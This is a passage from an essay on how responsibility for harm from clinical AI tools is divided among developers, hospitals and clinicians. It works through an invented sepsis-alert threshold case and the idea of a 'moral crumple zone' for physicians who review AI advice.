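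Practice Fusion's opioid alert fits the principle well because prescribers had no way to learn who had paid for it. In most cases, though, several parties share control. A developer chooses a default threshold, a hospital can change it, and each can say that the other should have checked. Disclosure can help divide the responsibility. If the developer told the hospital that the tool ignores readings more than 24 hours old, the hospital took on some responsibility by installing it anyway. But a developer could abuse this by burying one important limit among 200 trivial ones. Disclosure should therefore shift responsibility only to someone who could realistically understand the information and act on it.

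*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (McDaniels, 2026) describes an October commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* by Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School. Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at some diagnostic tasks. But what to do after a diagnosis depends on the patient's goals and circumstances and on which risks he should accept, and real patients often differ from those in trials. Departing from the textbook answer can be good medicine, but "someone must answer for that deviation," and they think it must be the clinician, however accurate AI becomes.

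They also argue that accountability improves decisions, because a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system "with nothing to lose." Johnetta Blakely, an oncologist in Tennessee, takes a similar view in *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026), saying it is her responsibility to make sure each order that carries her name is right for the patient.

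Accountability can make people more careful, but the mock-jury studies show that it can also push them towards whatever is easiest to defend. A radiologist who orders 81 extra tests is weighing her options differently because she will have to answer for the result. Another challenge comes from an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, which, as Medical Economics describes it, argues that where AI consistently outperforms physicians, it may also outperform physicians and AI working together. If so, making a clinician responsible for the decision leaves the patient worse off in those cases. Parsons and Rodman can reply that the evidence is strongest for diagnosis, while their argument concerns treatment, where there is often no single right answer to score against.

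The two views conflict less than they seem to. A clinician can be responsible for choosing to treat a frail man less aggressively than the guideline recommends, while the developer pays for harm from a wrong dose its software supplied. The views conflict if a developer or hospital takes "the clinician owns the decision" to mean that nobody else is responsible for what went into it.

### A threshold that hid an alert

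An invented case from Mello's teaching material shows how each view handles an error the clinician never saw. A hospital's sepsis tool checks 60 factors every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if a patient's risk reaches 25%. Mr. Park has just had surgery, and some of his vital signs are unusual for reasons unrelated to infection. He develops sepsis, but the tool does not alert his nurse, Ms. Dee. By the time she notices and calls a physician, it is too late to save him.

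Suppose that his score had reached 22%, and that the hospital's committee had raised the threshold from 15% to 25% a month earlier to reduce the number of alerts. It had not told the nurses. If responsibility follows control, the answer depends on facts about the committee and the developer:

| If this is what happened | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The developer knew that the tool missed many patients after surgery, and didn't say so. | Developer |
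| The developer said so, and the committee raised the threshold without testing it on the hospital's own patients. | Hospital |
| The hospital told nurses to stop their own sepsis checks and rely on the tool. | Hospital |
| Ms. Dee saw that Mr. Park was getting worse and waited for an alert. | Ms. Dee, and the hospital if it had encouraged her to wait |

Parsons and Rodman give a less complete answer. The physician who finally treated Mr. Park owns that treatment, but no clinician at the bedside decided to ignore a risk of 22%, because none of them knew about it. Parsons and Rodman say ownership is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision", and here there was no decision to reason about. Their view does apply to the physicians and nurses on the committee, who chose which risk patients should run and should be as ready to answer for that choice as a surgeon is for an operation.

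Assigning responsibility to whoever controls the threshold is also difficult in this case, because even a reasonable threshold misses some patients. Suppose that among 100 patients with sepsis, nurses' own checks used to catch 50 in time. The tool catches 70, including 40 of those 50. It saves more lives, but it misses ten patients whom the nurses would have caught, and Mr. Park may be one of them. If the committee had tested the new threshold, kept the nurses' checks as a backup and told everyone what it had done, his death would not show that it had acted wrongly. The hospital might then owe no compensation for negligence and deserve no blame. It would still owe his family an explanation, including that it chose the threshold knowing some patients would fall below it.

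It can give that explanation only if the software saved the score. Without a record of the 22%, the family can't show that a lower threshold would have triggered an alert, and the hospital can't find out whether it would have. Mello advises hospitals to record the software's inputs, outputs and version, and clinicians' reasons for accepting or rejecting its advice. Such records will help people who sue hospitals, which may worry hospitals, but they will also help a physician show that no alert reached her.

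### Whether the reviewer is there to take the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to a person nominally in charge of an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 Air France crash. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the later criticism concerned their errors.

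In the HeartWise case, the clause that gave physicians the final decision also helped the developer avoid a claim. FDA's independent-review test is whether a physician can check a recommendation, and developers may cite her ability to do so in court as a reason to blame her. Myers and two colleagues wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that people consistently see physicians as more liable than developers, hospitals or regulators. They think this is because people assume that whoever uses a technology controls it.

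There are good replies to the charge. Reviewers do catch errors, such as the overdose that the Wisconsin pharmacists found in an OpenEvidence answer. A rule that excused every physician who followed AI would remove one reason to look for such errors. Patients also benefit when one person who knows them has to account for their care, especially if the alternative is writing to a company that has never heard of them. Physicians rarely bear the cost of a claim alone, since malpractice insurance usually covers compensation and hospitals are often liable for their employees' errors.

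However, a physician can't insure her licence or her reputation, and a lawsuit can take years even if she wins. The other two replies are stronger, but they assume that she can properly review what she signs. If she can, holding her responsible is fair and probably makes patients safer, but otherwise her signature mainly determines who gets blamed.

A hospital can test whether its physicians are able to catch the AI's errors in the time they have. It could plant 20 errors among simulated recommendations, give physicians the same few seconds to review each recommendation as on a normal shift, and count how many errors they catch. If they catch only two, the hospital can't reasonably blame a physician for missing an error during a real shift.
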